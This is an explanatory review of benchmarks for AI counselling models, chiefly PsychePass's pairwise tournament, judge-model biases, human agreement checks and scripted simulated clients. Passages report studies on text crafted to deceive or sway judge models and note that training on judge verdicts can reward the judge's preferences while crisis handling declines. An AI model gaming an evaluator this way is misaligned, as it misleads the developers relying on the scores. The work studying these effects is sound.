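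Testers usually deal with such effects by changing the order of items between tests. PsychePass places its probes where they make clinical sense, which limits how far they can move, since a trauma disclosure at turn 2 would be odd. But the invitation to coffee and the question about the brother could come almost anywhere in the second half, and moving them would show whether position matters.

### How many probes make a stable score?

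*Need to Prove Psychotherapy Competence Fuels Heated Debate*, in Psychiatric News, reports on a 2004 debate about whether psychiatry trainees should have to prove their competence in psychodynamic therapy. Joel Yager asked the audience whether they would want a surgeon who had qualified through a written test or "a couple of clinical experiences". A couple of test remarks also give little evidence of a language model's competence, since the model may answer the same remark differently on a second run.

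PsychePass compares counsellors with each other and does not pass or fail them, but a pass rate makes the uncertainty easier to see. Suppose that 100 clients each make one crisis remark and the counsellor handles 80 of them acceptably. The standard error, which measures how much the rate would vary from one sample of clients to another, is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04

or 4 percentage points. A 95 per cent confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so the counsellor's underlying pass rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 72 to 88 per cent.

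Now suppose a second counsellor passes 70 times. If it met 100 different clients, the interval for the difference would run from about −2 to 22 points, so the two could be equally good. Testing both with the same clients can narrow the interval. If only the first counsellor passed with 15 of the clients, and only the second with 5, the interval would run from about 1 to 19 points. The first would then probably be better, but it would be unclear by how much.

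A counsellor that passes all 100 crisis probes could still have a failure rate of about 3 per cent, which is high when a failure may lead to a death. Measuring a pass rate near 80 per cent to within 2 percentage points would take about 1,500 clients.

Putting several probes for the same competency into each session reduces the number of sessions needed, but each probe adds less information than it would in a separate session, because results within one session tend to be similar. With five crisis remarks per client and a correlation of 0.3 between their results, 500 probes would carry about as much information as 227 independent ones, and the interval would be 75 to 85 per cent. A session with five crisis remarks would also be very unusual.

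These intervals account only for chance in the choice of clients and in the replies, not for mistakes by the judge model or quirks in the wording. If all 100 clients mention hoarded pills, the result applies only to hoarded pills, and the counsellor may do worse with a client who is giving away her belongings.

### Scales made for human therapists

Chen and colleagues measure diversity without a probe or a judgement. They use Distinct-N, the number of different sequences of N words in a text divided by the total number of such sequences. "I hear you. I hear how hard this is" has nine words, of which seven are different, so its Distinct-1 is 7/9, or 0.78. The ratio usually falls as a text gets longer, because common words repeat. This favours counsellors with short replies, and the 100-word limit applied only to general-purpose models.

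Varied wording is not obviously a therapeutic skill. A counsellor that repeats one comforting phrase all session seems not to be listening, and the pilot participants may well have objected to that. But therapists often repeat a client's own words to show that they have heard, and in a crisis it can be right to ask the same plain question twice. *Interpersonal competencies, responsiveness, technique, and training in psychotherapy* attributes between 6 and 12 per cent of client improvement to the therapist's empathy and a similar share to the alliance between therapist and client, but Chen and colleagues cite no comparable evidence for varied wording.

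*TherapyGym* (Huang, Chbeir and colleagues, 2026) takes its list of competencies from a scale that supervisors already apply to human therapists, the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale (CTRS). It has 11 items, including setting an agenda, understanding, collaboration, applying CBT techniques and assigning homework. Raters score each item from 0 to 6 using written descriptions. For the agenda, 0 means the therapist set none, 2 means it was vague or incomplete, and 4 means the therapist and patient agreed on specific problems. A 6 also requires priorities that fit the available time and that the therapist then follows. Four yes-or-no safety flags cover advice about medication and failures to address a crisis, abuse or severe difficulty in functioning.

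Some evidence suggests that scales of this kind measure something important. *Treatment specific competence predicts outcome in cognitive therapy for social anxiety disorder* found a link between therapists' rated competence and how their patients fared.

TherapyGym's simulated patients have a CBT case profile but no planned probes, and each session has five messages from each side. The judge model rates the session as a whole, because the CTRS works that way, so a low score for understanding does not show which remark the counsellor misunderstood. As in any session without planned probes, the absence of a crisis flag may only mean that the patient never hinted at danger.

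Established items can be hard to score too. Two licensed practitioners rated the same sessions, about a fifth of a set of 116. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.72 for pacing and 0.70 for homework, but only 0.35 for applying CBT techniques and 0.23 for guided discovery, which means helping patients reach their own conclusions. The last two items are probably the closest to PsychePass's "skill". If trained clinicians disagree about technique after reading a whole session, a judge model's rating of technique at a single turn should be treated with caution.

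Huang and colleagues also checked whether jargon could raise their judge model's scores. They inserted CBT terms into two or three of the counsellor's turns in each of 320 sessions. The average number of such terms rose from 1.9 to 6.4, but the average score stayed at about 0.23 when converted to a scale from 0 to 1. The same check on PsychePass would show whether a counsellor can win on skill merely by mentioning an empty chair.

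Using a CBT scale does not solve the problem of competing schools of therapy. The judge model scored 133 sessions led by human clinicians. The 110 that the dataset's providers had labelled as high quality averaged 0.41, and the 23 labelled as low quality averaged 0.13. The scores separated the two groups well, but the sessions were motivational interviewing, and even the high-quality ones averaged only 0.16 for agenda and 0.14 for homework. DeepSeek R1, a language model instructed to act as a CBT therapist, averaged 0.83 with simulated patients. That does not make it twice as good as the clinicians, who were practising a different kind of therapy with real people.

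## How are the replies scored, and what did the scoring find?

PsychePass ranks its counsellors through a tournament of pairwise comparisons rather than scoring them on a scale like the CTRS. For each pair, its judge model evaluates the sessions that the two counsellors held with the same client and picks the better counsellor on each competency.

### Comparing two counsellors instead of rating one

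Chen and colleagues chose comparisons because of a problem they call standard drift. A judge model that rates one session at a time has only a vague description of good counselling to go by, and its scores tend to bunch together, which makes it hard to rank a dozen counsellors. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) gives an example from general question answering. Two OpenAI models rated pairs of good answers to 29 questions on a scale of 1 to 10, and the two sets of answers averaged 9.3 and 9.4.

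When Yagubyan asked the same judge models which answer was better, they usually picked one, but not always the same one each time. Over 50 repetitions of each question, an average of 13.6 per cent of the verdicts went against the majority. Some of the extra differences that comparisons find between answers are therefore noise.

Comparisons also make judge models more sensitive to style. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, took the answer that a judge model had ranked lower and rewrote it to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The judges, four open models from 2024, then changed their preference in about 35 per cent of direct comparisons, but in only 9 per cent of cases when they scored each answer separately. Separate scores, however, are easier to manipulate with text written to deceive the judge, according to *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference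 with the Judgment Distribution* (2025).

A comparison of two counsellors is also fair only if both have faced the same kind of remark. The script largely ensures this, but the match is imperfect because the client model writes its message anew each time and the two conversations have already diverged. The judge model assesses the nine probed competencies only at the turns where the script tests them, and empathy and engagement over the whole session.

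### What the judge model reads

The judge model is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its prompt contains slices of both sessions and a description of each competency. A slice's heading can name the competencies that matter most there, and the prompt includes an instruction to focus on them. The model outputs A, B or tie for each competency, with a brief reason, and then an overall verdict.

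In one published example, the client is in despair because a small label spoiled her entry in an exhibition of insect specimens. Counsellor A acknowledges her frustration and tells her that one misplaced label cannot erase all her effort. Counsellor B tells her that she lost the grand prize because of the label, not the specimen, and that this proves her craftsmanship was already good enough to win. The judge model chose B as better on reframing because B challenged her all-or-nothing thinking. That verdict is reasonable, but A also challenges this thinking, more gently. B's reply is more assertive, and Tripathi and colleagues found that assertiveness alone can sway a comparison.

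Chen and colleagues report that, on most competencies, fewer than 5 per cent of comparisons ended in a tie. They take this as a sign that the competencies separate the models well, but it is weak evidence, because a judge model may pick a winner nearly every time even when two counsellors are equally good. When Tripathi and colleagues gave their judge models pairs of answers that were equally good by design, the models declared a tie in only 2 to 7 per cent of direct comparisons, yet gave both answers the same score in 85 to 93 per cent of cases when scoring them separately.

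The researchers also counted one-sided matches, in which one counsellor wins on all twelve competencies. These typically made up less than 10 per cent of matches between models of similar rank, and Chen and colleagues conclude that each competency provides an independent judgement. The low rate shows that the judge model is not just copying one overall impression twelve times, but the verdicts are probably still closely related. If they were independent and the counsellors evenly matched, one counsellor would win all twelve in only about 0.05 per cent of matches (2 × 0.5¹²). Even a rate of 2 per cent would be 40 times that.

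### Interleaving the sessions to reduce position bias

Judge models often favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt, a tendency known as position bias. In PsychePass's pilot tests, the session shown first won 56.8 per cent of comparisons and the one shown second won 37.5 per cent.

The usual remedy is to judge every pair twice, with the order swapped, so that position bias does not favour either counsellor overall. But when position decides both verdicts, each counsellor wins once and the pair looks level, even if one of them was better. Swapping alone would therefore have pulled every win rate towards 50 per cent, making the counsellors harder to rank.

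Chen and colleagues kept the swap and also split each session into stages. The judge model reads the first stage from counsellor A and then from counsellor B, the second from B and then A, and so on, so that neither counsellor always comes first. With this arrangement, the two positions won 47.4 and 46.0 per cent of comparisons.

*Split and Merge* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used a similar method earlier. It divided two answers into matching segments and showed them to the judge model alternately. GPT-4 then gave the same verdict whichever answer came first in up to 98 per cent of cases. Within each order, the same answer came first in every pair of segments, whereas PsychePass changes which counsellor comes first.

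*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) measured position bias in 21 judge models as how far the first position's share of wins was from one half. The bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for the small model Qwen 3 8B, and was 0.094 for DeepSeek V3.2. With ties excluded, PsychePass's figures correspond to a fall from about 0.10 to 0.01 on this measure. The original bias was thus fairly large but not unusual, and interleaving almost eliminated it in aggregate.

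A judge model could reverse half its verdicts after a swap and still give each position the same number of wins, so a balanced total doesn't show that individual verdicts are stable. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) measured such reversals in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, using news summaries of nearly equal length and quality. When the judge models had to name a winner, swapping the order reversed between 24 and 53 per cent of verdicts, depending on the model and prompt layout. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest rate.

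Zarei and colleagues suggest that a judge model falls back on position when it can find little difference in quality. Letting it answer "equal" and making it reflect on each criterion reduced the disagreement between the two orders by 44 to 65 per cent. PsychePass's prompt also allows ties and asks for reasons. Chen and colleagues found that, after interleaving, verdicts still changed with the order only for models of similar ability. The broad ranking therefore seems more reliable than the order of adjacent models.

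### A tournament in four rounds

PsychePass uses the Swiss system from chess to compare 12 models in 24 pairings, instead of the 66 needed for every model to meet every other. In each of four rounds, the models form six pairs, and each model meets an opponent with a similar record so far. Strong models soon meet other strong models, so few comparisons have an obvious winner.

For each pairing, the judge model compares the two counsellors' sessions with each of the 100 clients, once in each order. The 24 pairings therefore produce 24 × 100 × 2 = 4,800 comparisons, or 57,600 verdicts across the twelve competencies. The counsellors don't hold new sessions for each round, because the judge can reuse each model's 100 sessions against every opponent.

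The ranking saves comparisons by assuming that if A beats B and B beats C, A would also beat C. That inference is unsafe if the judge model has circular preferences and would put C above A. Zarei and colleagues checked trios of summaries in which the judge model had judged each pair consistently, and found circular preferences in at most 1.7 per cent. For some judge models, though, fewer than a fifth of the trios met that condition.

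Chen and colleagues tested the shortcut with six of the models. Each model took part in 600 comparisons in the Swiss version and 1,000 when it met every other model, and the final ratings did not differ significantly between the two. The full tournament is a harder case for the shortcut, because each of the 12 models meets only four of its eleven possible opponents in four rounds, compared with three of five in the test.

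### From wins to ratings

A win over GPT-5.2 should count for more than a win over the weakest model. To take account of this, Chen and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every competitor a rating r and predicts the result of a match from the difference between two ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(r_A − r_B) / 400))

Two models with equal ratings each have a 50 per cent chance of winning. A lead of 100 points gives the higher-rated model a 64 per cent chance, and a lead of 400 points gives it 91 per cent. All ratings start at 100, and a program adjusts them until the predictions fit the results as closely as possible. A tie counts as half a win. PsychePass fits all the results at once, so their order doesn't affect the ratings. Chess federations use the same curve for Elo ratings but usually update them after each game, so the order of the games matters there.

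The tournament included six general-purpose models and six built for counselling. The newest date from late 2025. The table gives the overall results and the ratings for each of three competencies.

| Model | Type | Rating | Win rate | Empathy | Crisis | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | General | 143 | 82.3% | 131 | 171 | 134 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | General | 138 | 75.5% | 163 | 116 | 148 |
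| Claude Opus 4.5 | General | 134 | 75.0% | 144 | 144 | 92 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | General | 126 | 69.7% | 153 | 103 | 133 |
| GLM-4.6 | General | 114 | 55.3% | 130 | 102 | 178 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | General | 104 | 50.4% | 98 | 106 | 180 |
| PsyLLM | Counselling | 90 | 46.2% | 139 | 74 | 23 |
| SoulChat2.0 | Counselling | 89 | 45.6% | 86 | 82 | 94 |
| Crispers-14B | Counselling | 85 | 43.7% | 71 | 79 | 126 |
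| PsycoLLM | Counselling | 67 | 26.8% | 36 | 82 | 40 |
| Psyche-R1 | Counselling | 61 | 20.9% | 34 | 78 | 25 |
| EmoLLM V3.0 | Counselling | 44 | 4.8% | 10 | 57 | 22 |

Every general-purpose model ranked above every counselling model. Chen and colleagues note that this contradicts earlier studies, in which counselling models often did as well or better. They suggest that the specialised models are better at a few skills, such as empathy or reframing, but lack the reasoning, general knowledge and ability to follow instructions that a long session requires.

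Size is probably a large part of the explanation. Crispers-14B has 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, while Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion. The table therefore cannot show whether training a model for counselling helps or harms it. Testing that would require comparing a specialised model with the general model it was built from.

PsyLLM's ratings are the most uneven. It came fourth on empathy, ahead of GPT-5.2, and was close to the average of 100 on engagement and reframing. Its ratings were between 70 and 74 on crisis, ethics and progression. Its rating of 23 for diversity may partly reflect longer replies, which lower Distinct-N scores.

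An overall rank can also hide a weakness in a strong model. Gemini 3 Pro came second overall, but its crisis rating of 116 was much closer to DeepSeek-V3.2's than to GPT-5.2's. Much of GPT-5.2's lead came from practical suggestions, where it was rated 208 and the next best model 146. The judge model comes from the same company as DeepSeek-V3.2, but any favouritism was not enough to lift DeepSeek-V3.2 above last place among the general-purpose models.

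### What the numbers can support

The ratings and win rates in the table are inconsistent. GPT-5.2 is rated 99 points above EmoLLM, so the formula gives it a 64 per cent chance of winning a match between them. EmoLLM should therefore win 36 per cent of its matches even if it only met GPT-5.2, and more against any other opponent. It won less than 5 per cent, which the formula would predict only if EmoLLM were rated about 520 points below its typical opponent.

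One possible explanation is that the program stopped adjusting the ratings too early. All ratings start at 100, and at first each one moves roughly in proportion to how far the model's win rate is above or below 50%. The top four and bottom three models fit this pattern, with ratings that differ from 100 by 1.2 to 1.5 points for each percentage point between their win rates and 50%. The researchers may also have used a different scale from the one they state.

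In either case, the order and the win rates are useful, but the size of the gaps between ratings is not meaningful. For example, GPT-5.2's 5-point lead over Gemini 3 Pro does not mean it would win 51 per cent of their matches. The win rates also need to be read with some care, because the Swiss system gives strong models strong opponents. GPT-5.2's 82 per cent therefore understates its strength, while PsyLLM probably earned much of its 46 per cent against other counselling models.

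Small differences in win rate may be due to chance. Each model took part in 800 comparisons, but these are 400 pairs of sessions, each judged twice, so the standard error of a win rate near 75 per cent is about 2 percentage points. Chance could easily account for the half-point difference between Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

Close rankings of language models are also often fragile because they depend on a small number of comparisons. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two models' answers. Removing 0.003 per cent of the votes, chosen for their influence, changed which model came first. Rankings from judge models were neither more nor less fragile than those from human votes. The same check on PsychePass would show how much the order of the top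 three depends on a few sessions.

### Later comparisons

Chen and colleagues built an online leaderboard where developers can enter new models, but the later published comparisons use different clients and scoring. In a small run with ten patient files, Huang and colleagues, who developed TherapyGym, had Claude 3.7 score eight models on the CTRS. Gemini came first, followed by GPT-5 and DeepSeek. Gemini scored 0.95 out of 1 for understanding, but all the models struggled to set an agenda and assign homework. The general-purpose models therefore also do well under a different scoring method, though the order at the top differs.

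*When Clients Stop Following* (2026) compares 19 counsellor models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini-3.1 and SoulChat2, using both cooperative and resistant clients. *PsyEvo* (2026) presents a counselling agent that keeps improving while in use and compares it with seven counselling systems and four general-purpose models, including the newer GPT-5.6-terra and Gemini-3.8-Flash. The scores for five of the counselling systems come from earlier publications, and the paper warns that model versions and the strictness of judging may differ even when the benchmark is the same.

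PsychePass's ratings are even harder to apply to new models. They come only from matches between the 12 models, so a new model has no rating until it has played some of them. A developer in late 2026 can reuse the tournament method, but the leaderboard ranks models that now have successors.

### Do human counsellors agree with the verdicts?

To check the judge model, Chen and colleagues asked two professional counsellors, each with more than 1,000 hours of experience, to assess 30 of the matches. They assessed each match on four randomly chosen competencies, which gave 120 judgements. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

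κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of judgements on which two raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. In the table, "strong" models are those in the top half of the ranking, and "weak" models are those in the bottom half.

| Models in the match | Judge model and counsellor 1 | Judge model and counsellor 2 | The two counsellors |
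|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and weak | 1.000 | 0.959 | 0.959 |
| Two weak | 0.748 | 0.765 | 0.879 |
| Two strong | 0.576 | 0.569 | 0.845 |

The main result is that the general-purpose models did better in these sessions than the counselling models. The agreement on unequal pairs supports this, because the general-purpose models make up the top half of the ranking and the counselling models the bottom half, but these pairs are also the easiest to judge.

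The judge model agreed with the counsellors much less when the comparison was between two strong models. If chance agreement is about 50 per cent, a kappa of 0.57 means that the judge model and a counsellor agreed on about 79 per cent of judgements, while the two counsellors agreed with each other on about 92 per cent. Chen and colleagues consider the lower figure natural, since the differences between strong models are subtle and the counsellors also agreed least there. But subtlety can't be the whole explanation, because the counsellors' kappa with each other fell only from 0.96 to 0.85. They could still see most of the differences, and the judge model missed some that both of them saw.

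A kappa of 0.57 is not poor for a judge model. The best of the 21 that Norman and colleagues tested reached 0.51 on MT-Bench, a widely used set of comparisons between chatbot answers. Norman and colleagues also show why kappa is worth calculating, since a judge model that agrees with people on 85 per cent of those comparisons has a kappa of only about 0.48.

The sample is small, though. If the 30 matches were divided equally among the three groups, each kappa is based on about 40 judgements, and the 95 per cent interval around 0.57 runs from roughly 0.3 to 0.8. The interval should probably be wider, because the four judgements about each match are not independent. Chen and colleagues also do not say whether the counsellors could see the judge model's verdicts, which would have made agreement more likely.

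The judge model matches the experts least well on the strong models. This is a problem because a developer choosing a model for a counselling service would probably be choosing among those. The most useful addition to the study would be more expert judgements on pairs such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

### Training a counsellor on the verdicts

Chen and colleagues also used the tournament to improve a model. They first trained a reward model, which scores a reply on a particular competency. They trained it on 9,193 examples from the tournament to score the winning reply higher than the losing one, so in effect it learned to predict DeepSeek-R1's verdicts.

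The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B, a small general-purpose model, by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce replies that earn a high reward. Qwen3-8B wrote eight replies at each of about 2,000 points in the conversations. The reward model scored them, and the training favoured those that scored above the average of the eight. The clients were the same 100 as in the tournament.

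The researchers compared the trained model with the original on 100 new client profiles. The trained model won 59.5 per cent of the comparisons, lost 26.0 per cent and tied the rest. (The paper's introduction gives 62 wins to 25 losses, without explaining the difference.) It improved on nine of the twelve competencies. The largest gains were in diversity, where the reported win rate rose from 4 to 92 per cent, and empathy, where it rose from 31 to 82. The two empathy figures add up to more than 100, so they cannot both be shares of the same set of matches, and it is unclear what the researchers compared.

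This is good evidence that a model can learn from the verdicts, and that it did not just memorise replies to particular clients. It is weaker evidence of better counselling. The test used profiles of new people but the same kind of script, and a model can learn to use a particular technique whenever a client mentions a dead parent. DeepSeek-R1 presumably judged the test as well, so the test would reward the same preferences the model was trained on. Chen and colleagues report no assessment of the trained model by human counsellors.

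The trained model did worse than the original on crisis, ethics and suggestion. Chen and colleagues explain that developers train general-purpose models to comply with requests and give direct advice, and that counselling training may weaken this tendency. They add that the trained model remains effective for therapeutic purposes.

The explanation is plausible for suggestion, since many therapists deliberately hold back advice, but it does not justify the other two declines. A counsellor that has learned to reflect feelings instead of assessing a client's risk has become more dangerous. This does not show in the overall result, because gains in empathy and varied wording can outweigh losses in handling a crisis. A developer who trains a counsellor on such verdicts should therefore set a separate minimum standard for crisis and ethics, and reject any version that falls below it, however many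 comparisons it wins.

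## Does a steered client tell good counselling from bad better than free conversation does?

A minimum standard for crisis or ethics is useful only if the test contains enough crises and boundary requests to measure a counsellor against it. Developers steer the client largely to guarantee that enough of them come up.

### The case for steering

Suppose a client voices suicidal thoughts in 5 per cent of free-form sessions. A hundred sessions would then include about five crises, though the number could easily be anywhere from one to nine. If the counsellor handles four of five crises well, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28 to 99 per cent. A script that puts a crisis into every session would produce 100 crises in the same number of sessions.

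In a free session, the counsellor influences which problems come up. Suppose counsellor A asks all its clients about dark thoughts, so that 10 out of 100 disclose them, and it responds well to 8. Counsellor B asks only about sleep and schoolwork, so only 2 out of 100 disclose such thoughts, and it responds well to both. B has the better success rate, 100 per cent against 80, because it avoided most of the crises. When the clients follow a script, both counsellors face a crisis in all 100 sessions, at the same turn and in similar words.

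Failures are also easier to trace. If a counsellor is rated poorly on crisis in PsychePass, its developer can go straight to the turns where clients mentioned self-harm.

Chen and colleagues argue for scripts on much the same grounds, but they do not report comparing the same counsellors with and without the script. They could have done this by keeping the 12 counsellors, the 100 profiles, the client model and the judge model, and removing only the turn-by-turn instructions. PsychePass also differs from earlier tests both in scripting the client and in having the judge model compare counsellors in pairs. If it distinguishes between counsellors better than a free-form test does, either change could be the reason.

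### Evoke-Sim's gated client

A study of smoking cessation comes close to the missing experiment. In *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the same three counsellors talk with a free-form client and with a steered one. The steered client, Evoke-Sim, is gated, meaning that it discloses information and moves to the next stage only when the counsellor meets set conditions. It has no plan for individual turns, so the results may not carry over to a fixed script.

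Evoke-Sim covers evoking, one task in motivational interviewing. The counsellor first brings out the client's mixed feelings about smoking and then strengthens the client's own reasons for change. Zhu and colleagues built the client profiles from transcripts of real smokers talking with an AI counsellor. GPT-5.2 sorted what each smoker said into general background, motivations to quit, barriers to quitting, and next steps the smoker might consider. Of the 106 transcripts, 83 yielded a usable profile.

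A session has three stages, and the client can only move forwards. In stage 1, the counsellor has to draw out at least one motivation and one barrier. In stage 2, it has to shift the balance of what the client says. A classifier labels each client message as favouring change, opposing it or neutral, and software calculates a change score from the last ten messages:

change score = messages favouring change − messages opposing change

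Six messages in favour of quitting, two against and two neutral give a score of 4. The client moves to stage 3 once the score reaches 3. In that stage, the counsellor has to discuss next steps and obtain a commitment, which is the goal of the session.

The client can also end the session early if the counsellor has not completed stage 1 after ten client messages, or has asked for next steps or a commitment three times before stage 3. In stages 2 and 3, it leaves if the change score falls to a floor between −3 and −6. The floor depends on how the real smoker had rated their confidence in quitting, its importance to them and their readiness, each from 0 to 10. If those ratings add up to 16, the client leaves at −5. If they add up to 5, it leaves sooner, at −3.

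A reveal policy controls what information the client model has. At the start, its prompt contains only the background, so it cannot reveal the client's motivations, barriers or next steps. Software adds at most one of these per turn, and normally only if the counsellor has asked for something of that kind. A counsellor who asks for three or more kinds at once gets nothing new. If the counsellor argues with or confronts the client, the client refuses to answer in stage 1, and in later stages expresses dismay and defends smoking.

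The free-form client uses the same profiles and nearly the same system prompt, but it sees the whole profile from the start and has no such rules. The researchers tracked its progress through the stages in the same way, so they could compare the outcomes.

Both clients and all three counsellors ran on GPT-5.2. The first counsellor, MINA, has a prompt that makes it judgmental and pushy. It uses fear, gives unsolicited advice, and presses harder when the client hesitates. The second, MIBot, has a prompt for good motivational interviewing and is the one the real smokers had talked with. The third, MI-Evoke, uses MIBot's prompt with an added step that chooses one or two techniques for each reply, partly based on the stage the client has reached.

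The table shows how often each counsellor reached the end goal. It also gives GPT-5.2's ratings of the transcripts, from 1 to 5, on the Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity code (MITI), an established scale.

| Counsellor | End goal, free-form client | End goal, gated client | MITI, free-form client | MITI, gated client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MINA | 89% | 0% | 2.19 | 1.05 |
| MIBot | 94% | 23% | 4.70 | 3.81 |
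| MI-Evoke | 100% | 99% | 4.44 | 4.37 |

At first sight, this is strong evidence for steering, because the gated client separated the counsellors widely, while the free-form client made a commitment to MINA almost as often as to the others. The differences between the three counsellors were still statistically significant with the free-form client, but they amount to about nine failed sessions for MINA, five for MIBot and none for MI-Evoke.

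Few real smokers would commit to a change after a session of bullying, so the free-form client was evidently too compliant. Such a client's agreement to change is weak evidence of the counsellor's skill.

### How much of the gap comes from the rules?

MINA's zero follows almost directly from Evoke-Sim's design. The client has to defend smoking or refuse whenever the counsellor argues or confronts, and MINA argued or confronted 12.5 times per session on average. Each defence of smoking lowers the change score, and a low enough score ends the session. The result shows that the classifier recognises confrontation and that the software applies the penalty, but a developer could learn as much by counting confrontations. With the free-form client, MINA argued or confronted 18.5 times per session, MIBot 0.2 times and MI-Evoke 0.02 times.

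MI-Evoke's 99 per cent has a different problem. Before each reply, the simulator's software gives MI-Evoke the client's current stage, the goal of that stage, the change score and the label of the client's latest message. This information would not be available with a real smoker, so a fair version of MI-Evoke would have to work out the stage from the conversation. The difference between 23 and 99 per cent reflects both the extra information and the step that chooses techniques, and the experiment cannot separate their effects.

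MIBot's result is the most informative, because MIBot rarely triggers the penalties and has no access to the signals. It brought out mixed feelings in every session, but the average final stage implies that about three-quarters of its sessions ended in stage 2. By the end, the clients had disclosed 90 per cent of their barriers but only 32 per cent of their motivations. MIBot apparently spent too much of the session on the reasons for smoking. A developer can act on that, but would hardly have suspected it from MIBot's 94 per cent success rate with the free-form client.

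The gated clients seem to have resisted MIBot more than the real smokers they imitate, though. Zhu and colleagues kept only profiles that contained at least one next step the smoker was willing to consider. Even if all 23 of the discarded transcripts lacked one, at least 78 per cent of the real smokers had talked about a next step with MIBot. The gated clients reached stage 3, the only stage in which they may discuss next steps, in about 27 per cent of MIBot's sessions. The comparison is inexact, because considering a step is less than committing to it and the real sessions were not limited to evoking.

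The researchers could find out whether 94 or 23 per cent is closer to the truth by running their classifiers over the original transcripts and counting how many real smokers reached the end goal with MIBot. They compared the simulated clients with the transcripts in other respects, such as how often a client invents facts, but they do not report this count.

The MITI ratings also weaken the case for steering, because the worst counsellor, MINA, already had the lowest ratings with the free-form client. It averaged 2.19, against 4.70 for MIBot and 4.44 for MI-Evoke. Steering did correct MINA's score for encouraging the client to talk about change, which was 3.94 with the free-form client and 1.06 with the gated one. The free-form client probably talked about change whatever MINA did, and GPT-5.2 credited MINA for it. An overly compliant client can therefore inflate a counsellor's score even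 on a sound scale.

The two clients also led to different MITI rankings of the competent counsellors. MIBot came first with the free-form client and MI-Evoke with the gated one. A wide gap between two counsellors is useful only if the better one scores higher, and Zhu and colleagues report no judgement by experts or real smokers that would show which ranking is right. They say further studies must establish whether Evoke-Sim's results predict how a counsellor does with people.

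### What free-form and guided tests achieve

A compliant client weakens a test less when the test rates the counsellor's replies, as most free-form and guided tests do. *MindEval* (Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 general-purpose models using 50 simulated patients, each with a detailed backstory but no plan for the session. A judge model scored each 20-turn conversation as a whole from 1 to 6 on five criteria, including clinical competence, professional conduct and the relationship with the patient.

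The 12 models' averages ranged from 2.16 to 3.83. When the researchers grouped those whose averages did not differ significantly, they got nine groups. Each of the top four models was in a group of its own, although adjacent models among them were less than a tenth of a point apart. This counts against the claim by Chen and colleagues that scoring sessions separately makes it impossible to rank models accurately. The ranking was also fairly stable, with 86 per cent of the pairs of models keeping their order when GPT-5 replaced Claude Haiku 4.5 as the patient.

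However, experts agreed less about MindEval's conversations than about PsychePass's. In MindEval, four psychologists rated three counsellors that had talked with the same patients. Any two psychologists agreed in 53 to 76 per cent of cases on which of two counsellors had done better, where guessing would give about 50 per cent. PsychePass's two experts agreed on about 92 per cent of judgements even when both counsellors were strong. PsychePass's script may explain part of this difference, since it gives experts particular replies to compare. But the rating method and the choice of counsellor models may also explain some of it. PsychePass's experts compared two counsellors directly, while MindEval's rated each conversation on a scale, and the two studies tested different models.

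The guided tests produced more mixed results. For *CARE-Bench*, psychologists wrote an average of five principles for each of 500 simulated clients, such as stubbornly refusing suggestions at first. Software turns the principles into yes-or-no questions and has the client model revise any reply that breaks a principle. Two psychology professionals talked with 50 of the clients, with and without the principles, and rated them from 1 to 7. Their rating of how much the client challenged the counsellor was 3.83 without the principles and only 4.08 with them, so principles of this kind probably do not make a client much harder to counsel.

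DeepSeek-R1 scored highest of the six counsellors in *CARE-Bench*, with 4.39 out of 5 for counselling skills. The other five scored between 3.45 and 3.81, and the two models built for counselling came last. One of these, CPsyCounX, also came last in PsychePass (under the name EmoLLM). *CARE-Bench*, a guided test without a script, therefore also ranked the general-purpose models ahead on counselling skills. CPsyCounX did slightly better than GPT-4o on empathy, and one specialised model in PsychePass also showed relatively strong empathy.

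*Ψ-Arena*, which shares several authors with PsychePass, shows how much the apparent gap between models depends on the measure. Eight models each counselled 100 clients instructed to move from building trust to diagnosis and then to looking for solutions. GPT-4o scored every session from the point of view of the client, a supervisor and the counsellor. The models' overall averages ranged only from 2.96 to 3.23, but their overall pass rates ranged from 39 to 84 per cent.

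The position of the pass marks can explain such a contrast. On the client's scale, a session passes with more than 42 of 64 points, or about 2.63 per item, and the models averaged between 2.53 and 2.75 per item. When averages are this close to the pass mark, a small difference between them moves many sessions across it. The overall pass rates are also inconsistent with their definition. A session should pass overall only if it passes on all three scales, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed overall in 84 per cent of sessions and on the supervisor's scale in only 47 per cent.

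In ClientCAST, another free-form test, the client model itself judges the counsellor by filling in questionnaires about the outcome of the session, its alliance with the therapist and its feelings (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024, *Towards a Client-Centered Assessment of LLM Therapists by Client Simulation*). To check the method, the researchers gave the model transcripts of 300 sessions between human clients and therapists, 213 high-quality and 87 low-quality, and asked it to answer as the client. Its scores for outcome and alliance clearly separated the two groups, especially when Claude 3 or Llama 3 played the client, but its scores for how positive or aroused the client felt did not.

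This check supports the questionnaires but is weak evidence about free conversation, because the client model only read finished sessions between people. When it talked with four LLM therapists that are now old, it gave them alliance scores comparable to those of the human therapists. The results with MINA give reason to suspect that the client was simply easy to please. The psychologists who worked on MindEval had the same complaint about its patients, who shared information quickly and accepted suggestions right away.

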